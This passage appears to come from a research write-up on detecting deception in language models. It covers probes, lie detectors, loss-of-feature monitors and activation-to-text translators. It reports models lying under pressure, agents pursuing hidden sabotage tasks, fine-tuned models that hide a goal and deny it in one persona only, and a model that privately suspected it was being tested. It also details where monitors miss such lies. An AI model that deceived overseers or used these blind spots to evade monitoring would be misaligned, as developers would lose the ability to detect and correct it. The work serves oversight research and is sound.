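Probes don't depend on labels like these, because researchers train them directly on examples of honesty and deception, but their coverage depends on which examples the researchers choose. The standard probe in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* learned to distinguish prompts telling Gemma 2 9B to pretend to be an honest person from prompts telling it to pretend to be a deceptive one. On ten datasets of other deceptive behaviour, its average AUROC was 0.689, where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.984 on a game in which the prompt told the model to lie, but only 0.374 on questions that pressured the model to lie about facts it knew.

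A score below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rate honest responses as more deceptive than lies, so the absence of an alarm would usually be evidence of deception. In one example, the prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. The model answered truthfully, and the probe flagged the answer. The researchers suggest that the probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie.

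A probe aimed at lies told under pressure raised the score for such lies from 0.374 to 0.697. A probe aimed at concealment raised the score for deliberate underperformance on tests from 0.518 to 0.657. Probes trained on examples from the same dataset as the test scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contain information that separates the honest responses from the deceptive ones, although some of it may be specific to the dataset.

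A monitor could run a probe for each of the study's 16 types of deception, but the false alarms would add up. If each probe had a false-alarm rate of 2% and they erred independently, 28% of honest responses would set off at least one probe. Because many of the probes give similar scores, the real figure would be lower, but the extra probes would also catch fewer additional lies.

A high overall score can also hide poor performance on one kind of lie. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for detectors in two sizes of Llama. The detectors separated instructed lies, which the prompt had asked for, from truthful responses almost perfectly, but they barely distinguished spontaneous lies from the truth. If instructed lies made up 90% of a test set, and a detector scored 0.99 on them and 0.55 on spontaneous lies, its overall score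 would be 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.55 ≈ 0.95. The score for spontaneous lies matters more in ordinary use, because few users ask a model to lie to them.

A monitor also needs a threshold for raising an alarm, which AUROC does not provide. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried to reproduce the results of a deception probe that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had built in 2025. They succeeded only after copying an apparent discrepancy between the published method and the code, which set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of average scores over whole responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had noted that small changes, such as using a different layer, can greatly change how many lies a probe catches.

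### Alarms on harmless text

In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two of Goldowsky-Dill's probes on text that resembles deception but isn't meant to mislead anyone, so every alarm the probes raised was false. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the text when asked for things like sarcasm, wrong answers as a game, or a character's lines.

| Kind of text | False alarms |
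|---|---|
| Sarcasm, "wrong answers only", reciting an actor's line | 87–100% |
| Speaking as a medieval peasant | 4% for one probe, 96% for the other |
| Speaking as an alien, paraphrasing or translating a lie | Below 36% |

Falsehood alone can't explain the alarms. The probes responded much more often to recited texts than to paraphrased or translated ones, although all three came from the same collection of deceptive replies. The instruction to play a role may have contributed.

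False alarms also indirectly make the absence of an alarm less informative. Suppose that 5% of the honest responses in the earlier example are sarcasm or role-play, and that the monitor flags 90% of these. The overall false-alarm rate rises from 2% to 6.4%, and the probability that a flagged response is deceptive falls from 23% to 9%. A developer who can't review that many alarms would have to raise the threshold, and the monitor would then miss more lies.

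### Asking a question and checking the answer

The best results so far come from much more varied training data. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on up to 153,000 transcripts from a collection of 163,016. Half of the collection's transcripts contain a statement that is false according to information the model should have. In most of these, that information appears earlier in the conversation or is common knowledge. The collection has 28 parts, including games, conversations under pressure to lie, and false reports about tool use. Some probes read a single token at each layer, while others combine information from many tokens and layers.

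An agent can sabotage a task without making any false statement, so the researchers added a question after each of its actions, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They then supplied the answers "No" and "Yes" and subtracted the probe's score for "Yes" from its score for "No". Subtracting removes any bias that the context adds to both scores. The values below are illustrative.

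| | Score for "No" | Score for "Yes" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent did something extra | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| The agent did only its task | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.8 |
| The probe doesn't cover this situation | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

This partly solves the problem that a default behaviour may have no feature to detect. An honest agent may have no feature that marks honesty, but the probe should detect a falsehood when the agent has to give a wrong answer. Low scores on both that answer and the agent's usual one would be a sign that the probe doesn't work in that situation. An ordinary monitor would just raise no alarm, and the user would be left to assume that all was well.

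Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the method on agents instructed to carry out a hidden side task. In SHADE-Arena, a set of such tests, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model reading the agents' actions as text. In BashArena, the scores were 0.980 and 0.976. These scores average over every threshold, and the probe's advantage was larger at the low false-alarm rates that a monitor needs in practice. In the model where the gap was largest, with false alarms on 1% of harmless steps, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than a text monitor did.

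Even at a rate of 1% per step, an honest agent would set off at least one false alarm in about 40% of 50-step tasks if the errors were independent. The researchers acknowledge that false alarms may be a problem in realistic use. The agents were also explicitly instructed to pursue the side task, so the results don't show how well the probes would detect sabotage that a model began on its own.

The researchers also tested the probes on lies that nobody could identify from the text. They used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B that developers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The same denial was a lie from one version and honest from another. The probes' AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five versions, about 0.8 for two and 0.63 for the last. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that earlier probes had failed on seven of these versions, so a broader training set may close some gaps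 in coverage. But simply comparing how likely the model was to admit or deny lying worked about as well as the probes on the typical version.

One of the eight versions promoted a fictional company, Bird Labs, when the prompt said that the user was an enterprise customer, and behaved normally with users of the free service. It told both groups that it did not have this goal.

| User, according to the prompt | Denials flagged, at a 2% false-alarm rate | Effect of no alarm on the odds that the model has the goal |
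|---|---|---|
| Enterprise customer | 94% | Divides them by about 16 |
| Free user | 2% | None |

Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model plays for free users "believes" it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe correctly detects no lie, but a tester who questions the model as a free user would learn nothing about how it treats enterprise customers. If unsafe conduct belongs to one persona, the features that mark it may be absent whenever that persona is inactive.

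### Watching for a feature to disappear

A monitor could also track a feature that is normally active and raise an alarm when it weakens. It wouldn't need examples of every kind of unsafe conduct, so it could detect an unforeseen failure if that failure switched off the feature. A monitor for marks of deception can detect only the marks its developers have discovered and similar ones.

A loss monitor, which detects when a normally active feature weakens, only works if the default behaviour has such a feature. If honesty is only the absence of deception, the monitor has nothing to track. The Assistant persona is a better candidate, because OpenAI's assistant latent is normally active and weakens in misaligned models. Activation capping works in a similar way, intervening when a model falls below its usual position on the Assistant Axis. No published study seems to have tested a loss monitor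 for deception.

The monitor also needs a stable baseline. Suppose a default feature averages 10 in ordinary replies, with a standard deviation of 2 in every situation, and the monitor raises an alarm when the feature falls below 6.

| Situation | Average value | Replies that set off the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replies | 10 | 2% |
| Failure that halves the feature | 5 | 69% |
| Harmless change of language or style | 7 | 31% |
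| Failure that doesn't affect the feature | 10 | 2% |

Harmless changes of this kind occur. In the other languages that Yoo and colleagues tested, the default persona falls below the minimum set for capping in English, so a monitor with that threshold would constantly raise false alarms. Role-play that a user has asked for would also cause them. Developers could measure a separate baseline for each language and type of task, but the monitor would then have to identify which one applies. They would also have to remeasure the baselines whenever they retrained the model.

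Failures that leave the feature unchanged are harder to detect. Some misaligned models still describe themselves as aligned AI systems, and a model could lie while keeping the Assistant's usual manner. A monitor that checks for loss of the Assistant persona might not detect either.

The two kinds of monitor could still complement each other if they missed different failures. In the opening example, the presence monitor misses 40 of 100 deceptive responses. A loss monitor that caught half of these would reduce the probability of deception without an alarm from 0.4% to 0.2%. If it caught only deceptive responses that the presence monitor had already detected, the probability would stay at 0.4%.

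### Translating activations into text

Monitors that read activations are becoming more important because models can increasingly reason without writing their reasoning down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted towards work with more immediate safety uses. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

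Translating activations into ordinary language can widen coverage, because researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to turn an activation into a written explanation, and another to reconstruct the activation from that explanation alone. Training minimised the squared distance between the original activation and its reconstruction. After training, the explanations preserved 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

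The method can reveal problems that nobody would have built a probe for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples where someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in another language. The explanations also revealed cases in which Claude appeared to suspect it was being tested but didn't say so.

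But an explanation that doesn't mention deception is weak evidence of honesty, because the reconstructions miss 20% to 40% of the variation. The explanations may also omit defaults, much as an SAE can, because the second copy can learn to add a constant property to every reconstruction, whether or not the explanation mentions it. The translators may still describe features of the Assistant, because Anthropic trained them on text resembling pretraining data, in which assistant replies are uncommon.

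The explanations can also contain false details, such as naming a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring tokens. They checked their findings with other methods, such as steering and inspecting the training data, but a monitor that has to judge a response immediately may not have time for such checks.

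Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
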